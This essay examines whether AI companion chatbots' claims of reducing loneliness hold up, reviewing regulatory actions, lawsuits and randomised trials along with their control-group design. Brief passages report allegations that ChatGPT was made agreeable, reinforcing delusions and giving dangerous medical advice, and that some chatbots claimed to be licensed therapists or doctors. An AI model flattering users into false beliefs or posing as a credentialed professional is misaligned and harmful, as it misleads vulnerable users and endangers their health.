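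In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. Luka wasn't among the seven. The orders could still be useful, because internal tests may show whether companies knew of harms that they left out of their advertising.

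Texas came closer to challenging a claim of benefit in August 2025, when its attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI for allegedly marketing their chatbots as mental health tools. He was also concerned about chatbots that claimed to be licensed professionals. That is a separate accusation, because a chatbot correctly presented as software could still do nothing for its users' mental health.

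Kentucky's January 2026 lawsuit against Character.AI and its founders is mainly about safety. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of marketing the product as safe while exposing children to sexual content and material about self-harm. The complaint also mentions characters that called themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors. Kentucky wants $2,000 for each wilful violation, which could add up to a large sum if a court counts each affected child separately. Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI is narrower. The state objects to a chatbot presenting itself as a licensed medical professional.

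The largest group of cases concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant. In October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users. The states are challenging OpenAI's safety claims, and a product can be unsafe for some users even if it makes most users less lonely.

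| Action | Form | What it mainly attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners and Replika, January 2025 | Complaint to the FTC | Benefit claims, and design that encourages dependence |
| Texas, August 2025 | Investigation | Benefit claims and false credentials |
| FTC, September 2025 | Information orders | Safety of children and teenagers |
| Kentucky, January 2026 | Lawsuit | Safety failures and claims of safety, with some false credentials |
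| Pennsylvania, 2026 | Lawsuit | False credential |
| Eight states and OpenAI, October 2026 | Lawsuits | Safety failures and claims of safety |

No regulator or court appears to have decided whether an AI companion improves users' wellbeing as its maker promised. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found that by late October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The states' cases against OpenAI had produced no rulings, and several families had settled with Character.AI. Moen's page belongs to an app maker, but it relies on court records and official announcements.

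One of the settled cases produced a ruling that could affect benefit claims. A Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed and said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The settlement left open whether it counts as speech. This matters because a companion can make benefit claims itself, such as telling a lonely user that talking to it every night will make him happier. A company could more easily disown that claim than a slogan on its website, especially if a user had created the character.

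The FTC acted against DoNotPay for advertising its AI service as a "robot lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and an order finalized in 2025 bars it from making such comparisons without evidence. By the same reasoning, a company that presents its AI companion as equal to a therapist would need evidence from comparing the two. However, DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on the allegation, and the quality of legal work is easier to assess than how well a companion comforts someone.

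Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which is likely to limit what its users can recover. Forty attorneys general asked the court to protect customers in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) focuses on private conversations about mental health and relationships, which a buyer might acquire along with the business. The states also worry that a new owner could reverse the company's limits on children's use. They did not ask the court to decide whether the characters made anyone feel better.

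### The British rules

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry funds, applies a code that requires companies to hold documentary evidence before publishing claims that consumers would regard as objective. A company would therefore need evidence before advertising that its AI companion reduces loneliness, as it would in the United States. For health and beauty claims, the evidence should include trials on people where relevant. Advertisers also must not discourage people from getting essential treatment for conditions that need medical supervision.

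The penalties differ more than the rules. The ASA can tell a company to withdraw or change an advertisement and publish a ruling against it, but it can't impose a fine. It can refer persistent offenders to other authorities, including the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which since April 2025 has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. That is a stronger penalty than the FTC can threaten for a first unsupported claim, though the CMA would still have to choose to pursue AI companion companies.

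Elsewhere in Europe, the best-known penalty against a companion maker is the €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on Luka, the maker of Replika, in 2025. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) presents the fine as a warning about age checks. The fine did not concern evidence of benefit, and Luka could fix its age checks and its handling of personal data without changing its claims about loneliness.

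### What enforcement changed in brain training

Lumosity stayed on sale after the FTC's order, which regulated what the company said about its games. In November 2016 its chief executive, Steve Berkowitz, told Fortune that the FTC had objected to "the advertising language" and never to the quality of the product. But the language was a problem because the company couldn't show that the games did what it claimed, so the objection also concerned the product.

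The FTC settled with Focus Education in 2015, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Still Paying Attention* (2016). In May 2016 it settled with LearningRx, a chain of training centres that had claimed to help with conditions including ADHD and dementia. LearningRx agreed to pay $200,000. It was the FTC's third case in the industry in about 16 months.

It is harder to say how much the industry responded, because nobody seems to have compared a representative sample of its advertisements from before and after 2016. Scientists published their open letter and their long evidence review in the same period, so any improvement could be due to those instead. The marketing of the 2026 dementia result suggests a partial change. Posit Science and Cogmed cited a real randomised trial with a long follow-up, which is much better than no evidence, but both made claims that went beyond what the trial had tested.

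Enforcement was also slow. The Lumosity order covered people who had subscribed as early as January 2009, seven years before the settlement, even though the company didn't fight the case. Campaigners had alerted regulators to Prevagen about nine years before the verdict, according to *Jury Hands Down Verdict in Prevagen Deceptive Marketing Case*. By the time the court ordered Quincy Bioscience to remove the claims in December 2024, the company had already taken its memory claims out of its marketing. A companion maker that fought for as long could replace the model behind its chatbot many times before a court ruled on the original advertisement.

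The law may achieve more than these delays suggest, because some companies drop doubtful claims after their lawyers read the guidance or a rival's settlement. Nobody can count those claims because they never reach the public.

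## Whether relief after a conversation lasts

FTC staff expect a company's evidence to cover the whole period for which it claims a benefit, so the maker of an AI companion needs to know whether users feel less lonely for an hour or for a year. Researchers disagree about how much an hour of relief matters. Some treat relief after a chat as the benefit itself. A man who feels less alone on Tuesday evening has had a better evening, however he feels on Wednesday. Others compare it to a higher score on a brain training game, which is easy to produce and measure but may not carry over to the rest of life.

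The comparison with games is a little unfair to companions, because an hour without loneliness has some value in itself, while a higher score has almost none. But the comparison fits a claim such as "reduces loneliness", because few buyers would take that to mean relief that ends the same day.

Psychologists define loneliness as a painful gap between the social contact a person has and the contact she wants. Momentary loneliness is how strongly she feels that gap at a given moment. It can change within minutes, and almost everyone feels it sometimes. Lasting loneliness is the level she keeps returning to over weeks or months. A student in a new city might feel fine during a phone call with her sister and still be lonely for most of the term.

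Questionnaires can measure momentary or lasting loneliness, depending on the wording. For momentary loneliness, researchers ask how much people agree, at that moment, with statements such as "I feel left out". For lasting loneliness, they ask how often people feel, for example, that they are no longer close to anyone.

### What fifteen minutes with a companion does

Much of the evidence for momentary relief comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which reports six studies. The first two show that lonely people use these apps. Loneliness came up in about 5% of conversations on Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and in 19.5% of Replika's App Store reviews, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Reviews that mentioned loneliness also gave higher ratings, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that the apps caused any relief.

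In the third study, an experiment, people recruited online rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes on one activity. The table gives the average scores, with higher numbers meaning more loneliness.

| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
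| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion did about as well as a human stranger and clearly better than sitting alone without a phone. De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that it did better than YouTube, but this is less certain, because the difference was 3.7 points and the paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 8. The groups were small partly because about half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, although the researchers report similar results when they ignore the question that most of them got wrong.

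Their fifth study was much larger and gives better evidence about why a chat helps. It randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4: a caring companion called Jessie, a general assistant that avoided emotional replies, and a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, grammar and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant, but didn't change significantly with the limited chatbot. The assistant could discuss just as many topics as Jessie, so most of the relief depended on Jessie's manner.

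De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the relief to feeling heard, the sense that someone understands you and listens with attention, empathy and respect. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, users averaged 71 with Jessie, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited chatbot. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers changed the chatbot's whole manner at once, and people who end a chat in a better mood may also rate the chatbot as a better listener.

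Asking people about loneliness before the conversation may have made them think about it, so in the sixth study the researchers asked 713 people only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion were still less lonely than those given the limited chatbot (d = 0.40). It is therefore fairly safe to say that a friendly chatbot can relieve loneliness for a short time.

### What relief would look like if it built up

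A longer study can distinguish relief that builds up from relief that simply repeats, provided it measures loneliness before each chat as well as after. Suppose that people in a comparison group score 40 all week. With invented numbers, the two patterns would look like this:

| Pattern | Day 1, before chat | Day 1, after chat | Day 7, before chat | Day 7, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief builds up | 40 | 34 | 28 | 22 |
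| Relief repeats | 40 | 34 | 40 | 34 |

The score drops by 6 points during each chat in both rows, so the way to distinguish them is to look at the score before the chat on day 7. If that score is well below the comparison group's, some relief has carried over from the earlier days.

De Freitas and colleagues collected this kind of data in their fourth study. Of the people who completed it, 314 talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week and 362 only reported their loneliness once a day. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a drop of 5.9 points (d = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six.

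Jessie's users also became less lonely over the week, by about 0.9 points a day. But loneliness fell faster in the control group, by 1.4 points a day, and its members only answered the questions, so the decline among Jessie's users doesn't show that relief built up. The researchers suggest that a daily question about loneliness may itself have felt caring. People may also give milder answers when they fill in the same form every day.

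The scores before each chat don't suggest that much relief carried over either. The control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the three of the seven days for which the paper gives figures. Jessie's users averaged 36.6 before their chats over the whole week. This is a rough comparison, but it suggests that by the time people opened the app again, they were about as lonely as people who had never used it.

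The abstract says that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". People did feel better after each chat, but the study doesn't show that the chats left them less lonely at the end of the week. De Freitas himself adopts the narrower reading in his 2026 paper, where he writes that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions" and calls the relief acute rather than durable.

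### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

In 2026 Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues published a trial that tested lasting loneliness more directly. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes the design. The researchers recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones. They randomly assigned each student to one daily task for two weeks. One group texted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Another texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Everyone completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and again on day 15.

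After two weeks, only the students who texted another student had become significantly less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for both the group that talked to the chatbot Sam and the journal group, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but Sam did no more than the journal to reduce loneliness over the two weeks.

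The result also complicates the explanation based on feeling heard. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so if being listened to were enough to reduce lasting loneliness, Sam's group should have gained the most. Fortune (2026) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley, who doubts that a chatbot can give people the "sense of being known by another person". Students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner, and Li suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it. The trial couldn't test this, because it didn't randomly assign students to give more or less care.

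There is also a more practical explanation. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a fellow student can invite you to a study group or a campus event. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. They may have been less lonely because they had met someone they might see again, regardless of what the texts said.

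### How far the objections weaken the result

De Freitas raises two objections to the trial. One is that the human pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting. This weakens the claim that texting a person works better than texting a chatbot, because even a short meeting can build some trust and make a stranger seem like a possible friend. A fairer test would have paired students who had never met.

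But the meeting doesn't affect the comparison between Sam and the journal, which matters more for a company's claim that its companion reduces loneliness. Whatever happened in the human group, Sam's group did no better than students who wrote one sentence a day.

De Freitas also objects that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. This could affect the comparison with the journal, because a companion that remembered what a user was studying might have done better than one that asked every evening.

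Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether memory matters in a four-week trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly decided whether each person's chatbot could draw on earlier chats. People rated the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without, and saw the chatbot with memory as slightly more of a friend. But memory had no detectable effect on their emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. Jessie also had a memory in the week-long study, and the relief still didn't build up. So forgetfulness probably isn't the main reason for Sam's result, although memory might matter more in a relationship that lasts a year.

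The choice of participants is a more serious limit. Most of the students weren't very lonely at the start, so they had less room to improve, although the human group still did. They also had hundreds of potential friends nearby. Dunn says that companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, and the trial can't rule that out.

The trial also can't rule out a small benefit, because with about 100 students in each group it could easily miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and companies can now use much more capable ones. Users might bond better with a better model, but Sam already gave more empathy than the students' human partners, so a company would need to show that improving the conversation further reduces lasting loneliness.

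### Three weeks, four weeks and a break from AI

Other trials have looked for lasting effects over longer periods, including one of a commercial product. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly after three weeks in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and place in their community.

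Replika's users did differ from the word-game players in one way. After one week and after two, they reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, but the difference had disappeared by the end. The earlier scores could mean that Replika had encouraged people to seek contact, or that it had left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

Some users also thought Replika had helped more than the questionnaires showed. The more humanlike people found it, the more likely they were to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they didn't score higher on social health. People in the ACTIVE trial also reported a benefit that a separate test didn't show. With Replika, both measures were self-reports, so it is harder to say which one to believe.

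Guingrich and Graziano contacted participants again four weeks after the trial. Of those given Replika, 22% had kept using it, compared with 62% of those given word games. The follow-up could have shown what happens to loneliness after people stop using Replika, but the researchers asked about social health and the wish for company and left out the loneliness scale.

A trial of this size can also miss small effects. In the Flourish trial, Cachia and colleagues found a statistically significant but tiny reduction in loneliness over six weeks (a standardised coefficient of −0.03).

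The trial by Kirk and colleagues was much larger. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the inner workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to give some people a warm chatbot that sought a relationship and others a cool, formal one. At first the warm versions were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people liked the cool versions more than they had at the start. The warm versions also improved mood more after a chat, but this effect faded over the month.

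After four weeks, people with warm chatbots were no better off than people with cool ones. The difference in social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. That interval leaves room for only a very small benefit from the warmth that companion makers advertise. The result doesn't show that chatbots in general have no effect, because everyone in the trial had one.

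Kirk and colleagues also asked another 1,506 people to have a single conversation and tested them again a month later. People who had discussed emotional topics every weekday ended the month with about the same emotional health as people who had talked to the chatbot once. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial. In the large French experiment, which had a proper comparison group, four weeks of chats left people lonelier.

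The most recent trial reversed the usual design by taking AI away from people who already used it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference was 0.16.

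This gives little direct evidence about companions, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The follow-up result is also weaker than it looks, because only 442 people answered the last survey and those who had taken the longer break said they were still using AI less. The lower loneliness might not have lasted if they had fully returned to their old habits. Emotional state and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

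But the method would suit companions well. If Replika lowers its users' lasting loneliness, people who give it up should become lonelier than people who keep it. The trial would have to last longer than two weeks, because people who miss their companion in the first few days may feel worse even if it never made them less lonely overall.

Surveys that follow people for a year cover a longer period. One such survey, of 2,000 adults, found that heavier chatbot use predicted slightly more loneliness later, and that loneliness also predicted heavier use later. Because the survey didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, it can't establish that chatbot use caused the loneliness.

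### The study that would divide the two sides

Both sides can accept that a conversation with a caring chatbot often relieves loneliness for a while, and that trials lasting one to four weeks have found little or no sign that the relief builds up. They disagree about how much temporary relief matters. Li told 404 Media that people feel happy when they eat candy too, and her colleague Dunigan Folk compared chatbots to "social junk food". Someone who values the relief for its own sake could answer that patients are right to take painkillers for arthritis even though the drugs don't cure it.

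How much the relief from a chat is worth depends partly on how long it lasts, and the studies leave this surprisingly open. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness right after a chat and not again until the next day. If a 6-point drop lasts one hour, it lowers a person's average loneliness over a 16-hour day by less than half a point. If it lasts eight hours, it lowers the average by 3 points, which would be a real improvement even if the person needed another chat the next morning.

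Researchers could test whether relief lasts by sending questions to people's phones at random times of day. They should recruit lonely people who want a companion, since these are the likely customers and existing trials mostly tested people who weren't especially lonely. The researchers would randomly assign half to use a companion and half to do an equally appealing activity for three months. They would then ask everyone to stop, and measure loneliness again a month or two later.

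If chats relieve loneliness for as long as people keep using the chatbot, the companion group will be less lonely throughout the day, including when nobody is chatting, and will return to its old level after stopping. If chats give only momentary comfort, the group will be less lonely only in the minutes after a chat, and its daily average will be no better than the other group's or even worse. A company that claims a lasting reduction in loneliness needs to show that the companion group is still less lonely a month or two after giving up the chatbot.

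## What an AI companion should be compared with

Researchers testing whether an AI companion has lasting benefits must choose what the comparison group does, if anything, and that choice can make the same app look useful or almost useless.

Suppose a company tests its companion on lonely adults for eight weeks. On a wellbeing questionnaire with a standard deviation of 6, the app group improves by 3 points. A waitlist control group, which gets nothing during the trial and the app afterwards, improves by 1 point. Another group keeps a journal for the same number of minutes a day and improves by 2.4 points. With these invented figures, the company could report either of two effect sizes:

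against the waitlist, d = (3 − 1) / 6 = 0.33

against journaling, d = (3 − 2.4) / 6 = 0.10

If scores follow a bell curve, the average app user ends up ahead of about 63% of the waitlist group but only 54% of the journal group. The waitlist group's 1-point gain comes from the passing of time and regression to the mean. The journal group's extra 1.4 points might come from thinking over the day, from a new routine, or from expecting to feel better, and the app could offer all of these too. Only the app's last 0.6 points require something that a journal lacks. A company that leaves out the journal group won't learn this, and it will also save money, because detecting an effect of 0.10 takes a much larger trial than detecting one of 0.33.

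### Six comparisons and the claims they support

| Comparison group | Question it answers | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (life as usual) | Are people better off if they get the app? | "People given this app felt better than people who weren't" |
| Waitlist | Are people better off getting the app now than waiting for it? | The same claim, with more caution |
| Journaling | Does the app do more than a free activity that takes as long? | "Works better than keeping a journal" |
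| A plain chatbot | Does the companion's warmth, memory or personality add anything? | A claim about that feature |
| Another person | Does the app comfort people as well as human company does? | "As good as talking to a friend" |
| Usual care | Does the app add to the help people already get, or replace it? | A claim about treatment |

Neither a waitlist group nor a no-treatment group gets anything during the trial, but someone on a waitlist who expects help in six weeks may put off joining a club or calling a counsellor, and may be disappointed about having to wait. Either would make the app look better than it is. People in a no-treatment group have less reason to delay.

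Journaling is a harder comparison, and perhaps a slightly unfair one, because writing about the day might itself help people. An app that only matches journaling could still be worth having, but most buyers would want to know that a notebook works equally well.

A plain chatbot is the closest thing to a placebo. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* describes a similar control in two trials of an app meant to retrain attention by showing dots in a set pattern. The control group used the same app with the dots in random places. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of warmth by giving half their participants a cool, formal chatbot. This kind of comparison can't show whether any chatbot is better than none, because every participant gets one. The two groups may also expect different benefits. A lonely person given a chatbot that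 only does arithmetic, as some were in De Freitas's experiments, is unlikely to expect it to improve her mood.

If a company says its companion is as good as a person, the comparison group has to talk to people, as one group did in the Canadian trial of students texting strangers. The company should state in advance how much worse the companion could be and still count as equally good, then show that any shortfall is smaller than that. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial will often miss a real difference.

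Usual care means whatever help people with the problem normally get, such as visits to a family doctor. Researchers disagree on how to classify it. *Mobile phone-based interventions for mental health* (Goldberg, Lam and colleagues, 2022) counts it as an inactive control if the app group gets it too. *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists it as an active control, alongside sessions with a therapist. A reader who sees "active control" in a summary therefore has to check what the control group did.

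A waitlist is the easiest comparison and the most common. The review that describes the moving dots found 11 trials that used a waitlist and five that used another app. The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, also used a waitlist. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* covers 14 trials of software designed as treatment, about half of which used a waitlist or usual care. Three of these products were tested against a waitlist, and none of the three had clearance from the Food and Drug Administration at the time, though with so few products this may be a coincidence.

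### Why people who know they have the product report improvement

A student who is asked on a questionnaire how often she has felt left out lately has to estimate, because nobody keeps count. If she has spent those weeks with an app she believes will help, she may more easily remember the evenings when she felt fine. She may also want to please the researchers, or to feel that she hasn't wasted her time. Any of these can make her answer more positive, even if she isn't lying.

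Expectation can also change what people do. *Supporting Visual Working Memory in Healthy Aging* lists confidence, motivation, effort and persistence among the ways expectation might affect performance. Someone who expects to become less lonely might accept an invitation she would otherwise have refused. Her life would really improve, but any product she believed in might have had the same effect.

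An active control is supposed to account for placebo effects by giving both groups an activity they expect to help. Walter Boot, Daniel Simons and colleagues argued in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013) that it often fails to do so because people expect different results from different activities. They called the failure to match expectations "a fundamental design flaw".

In several experiments, people who played fast action video games improved more on tests of attention and perception than people who played slower games for the same amount of time. The University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* describes two surveys, of 200 people each, in which Boot and colleagues checked what people would expect from such games. Participants watched a short video of either the action game Unreal Tournament or one of two slower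 games, Tetris and The Sims. They then saw the tests and predicted whether playing that game would improve their scores. People expected more from the action game on exactly the tests where action players had improved more.

This doesn't prove that expectation caused the improvement. The people surveyed never trained, and they might have guessed correctly which abilities an action game exercises. But the experiments couldn't rule out expectation, even though each had an active control. The same problem could easily arise with companions. People might expect a word game to sharpen their vocabulary and a companion to make them less lonely, and a trial that measured only loneliness would then favour the companion.

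Unequal expectations usually bias results in the product's favor, which makes a finding of no benefit more convincing. For example, if Guingrich and Graziano's participants expected more from Replika than from word games, the lack of any difference in loneliness is stronger evidence against a benefit from Replika.

### Two flyers and an hour of practice

In 2016 Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues tried to produce an expectation effect by recruiting students with two different flyers. According to Cosmos' *Is brain training a sham?*, one flyer advertised "brain training and cognitive enhancement" and said numerous studies had shown that memory training could increase fluid intelligence, while the other offered course credit and didn't mention the study's purpose.

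Both groups, of 25 people each, did the same hour of memory exercises, which is far too little to make anyone more intelligent. They took intelligence tests before the session and again the next day. Those who had answered the brain training flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, and the others didn't improve. In George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects*, Foroughi says that brain training "may or may not be effective" and that his team tested only the placebo effect.

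The finding was alarming because this kind of recruitment was common. Foroughi and colleagues checked 19 studies from an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) and found that 17 had openly advertised for people interested in brain training.

However, people chose which flyer to answer instead of being randomly assigned one, and those who chose the brain training flyer believed more strongly that intelligence can change. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, describe an earlier attempt to repeat the experiment with groups that held this belief equally strongly. Neither group's intelligence scores improved. Liu and colleagues then used an optimistic poster to recruit 50 students, 25 who strongly believed that intelligence can grow and 25 who didn't. Again, neither group improved significantly. All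 these experiments were small, but together they give reason to doubt the jump of 5 to 10 points.

Later research is also divided. Goncalves et al. (2026) list trials of mental training that found expectation effects and others that didn't.

The best evidence that expectations matter little for test scores comes from *Quantifying the Difference Between Active and Passive Control Groups in Cognitive Interventions* (Au, Gibson and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 42 papers on trials that had both an active control group and one that did nothing. On tests of mental ability, the active groups improved by only 0.06 standard deviations more than the inactive groups, a difference that chance could explain. The groups that received the training improved by 0.25 standard deviations more than the active groups and 0.31 more than the inactive ones. Au and colleagues accept that either expectations have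 little effect on such tests or the control activities didn't raise expectations.

This analysis doesn't justify using a waitlist in companion trials, because the researchers deliberately left out questionnaires, and most companion trials rely entirely on them. Belief seems to affect people's opinions of their performance more easily than the performance itself. In *Beyond expectations* (2026), an online experiment with older adults, people led to expect better scores thought they had benefited but did no better than the control group. Expectation is therefore probably a bigger problem in trials of companions than in trials of brain training.

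### How app effects shrink against stronger controls

Goldberg and colleagues provide the clearest figures on how much the measured effect of a mental health app depends on the control group. They gathered 14 meta-analyses covering 145 randomised trials and 47,940 people, and separated the results by type of control group. The table shows the effect sizes for smartphone programmes, some of which included human support.

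| Outcome | Against nothing or a waitlist | Against another activity | Against an activity meant as treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.47 | 0.09 | |
| Anxiety | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Depression | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Quality of life | 0.35 | | 0.02 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. The effect on stress falls by about four-fifths when the control group does another activity. The effects on anxiety and depression also shrink in that comparison but remain significant, so these programmes probably offer more than a way to pass the time.

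The columns come from different sets of trials, so the control group may not explain the whole drop. Some of the later columns also have few participants. The quality-of-life figure of 0.02 comes from six trials with 388 participants, compared with 37 trials and 4,672 for the 0.35.

Some apps beat active controls. Goldberg and colleagues report that meditation apps reduced depression more than other treatments did (d = 0.28, from five trials). *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* reports an effect size of 0.59 for apps based on cognitive behavioural therapy compared with active controls, though from only two trials. A companion maker therefore can't argue that any app would look useless in a fair comparison.

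Many reviews average over different kinds of control, which hides how much the result depends on the control. Goldberg and colleagues had to exclude 36 meta-analyses for this reason. The chatbot review by He and colleagues has the same problem. Of its 32 trials, 14 used a waitlist or assessment only, eight gave the control group something like a self-help text, and ten used what the researchers class as active controls. Their main effect size for depression, 0.29, combines all three. They call chatbots "research-proven interventions", but a buyer can't tell from that figure whether a chatbot would help her more than a self-help book.

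Participants also drop out of dull control conditions. In the trials that He and colleagues reviewed, 58% of people in the control groups dropped out, compared with 39% of those who got a chatbot, so the two groups may no longer have been alike by the end.

### The Flourish trial

The Flourish trial, one of the stronger trials of a wellness chatbot that people can download, compared the app with a waitlist. In autumn 2024, Cachia and colleagues recruited 486 undergraduates at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College, a two-year college in California. The students received course credit for taking part. A computer randomly assigned them to get the app immediately or join the waitlist, and they answered questionnaires at the start and after two, four and six weeks.

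Flourish offers more than companionship, because its chatbot, Sunnie, talks with users about their feelings and then suggests exercises such as keeping a journal, going for a walk or paying a friend a compliment. The researchers asked students to try to use the app at least two days a week, and 43% did so throughout. The analysis included everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. About 74% of the app group and 70% of the waitlist group answered the final questionnaire, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain much of any difference between the groups.

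The table shows the average scores. The last column is the app group's change minus the waitlist group's change.

| Measure (range) | App, start to week 6 | Waitlist, start to week 6 | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings (0–36) | 18.93 to 19.38 | 18.48 to 17.21 | +1.72 |
| Resilience (6–30) | 18.67 to 19.31 | 19.04 to 18.73 | +0.95 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | 5.64 to 6.11 | 5.61 to 5.68 | +0.40 |
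| Loneliness (3–9) | 5.58 to 5.10 | 5.60 to 5.40 | −0.28 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | 15.23 to 14.99 | 15.41 to 13.67 | +1.50 |
| Flourishing (8–56) | 44.59 to 44.92 | 44.97 to 44.34 | +0.96 |
| Negative feelings (0–36) | 12.84 to 12.29 | 13.35 to 12.85 | −0.05 |

The app group did significantly better on the first six measures. There was no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work. At week six, the app group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings, or about 0.26 after adjusting for its slightly higher starting score. The difference in loneliness was small, at roughly 0.17 standard deviations. The study's coefficient for loneliness, −0.03, looks smaller still, but it describes a trend over time and isn't comparable with a difference in standard deviations.

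The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, but the p values for the six trends lie between 0.02 and 0.05. The simplest correction for testing eight main measures requires a p value below about 0.006, so none of the trends would pass it.

About three-quarters of the difference in positive feelings came from a decline in the waitlist group. Cachia and colleagues interpret this as the app protecting students from the strain of the term, which included exams. That is plausible, but waitlisted students may also have felt worse because they were disappointed at having to wait. Many had probably signed up for the credit, though, and didn't much mind.

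Comparing the app with a waitlist also can't separate the app's effect from the effect of students' belief in it. The researchers introduced Flourish to the app group as "a free, science-based well-being app", which is a little like Foroughi's optimistic flyer. The comparison can't show which part of the app worked, either. Suggestions to journal and compliment friends might have helped just as much on a printed sheet.

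Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacked an active control, and suggest that students' written comments support the results. When asked what using Flourish was like, 58% described some improvement in their wellbeing. But these students knew they had the app, so expecting it to help could explain the improvement they described.

The lack of any effect on negative feelings is better evidence in the app's favour. If students had given favourable answers to every question, they should have reported less anxiety and anger as well. But expectations could still explain the result, because in Boot and colleagues' surveys, people expected an activity to help with some things and not others. A student who is told that an app is for wellbeing and spends six weeks on gratitude exercises might expect to feel calmer and more connected, but not less angry. The researchers don't report what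 the students expected, so readers can't check whether this happened.

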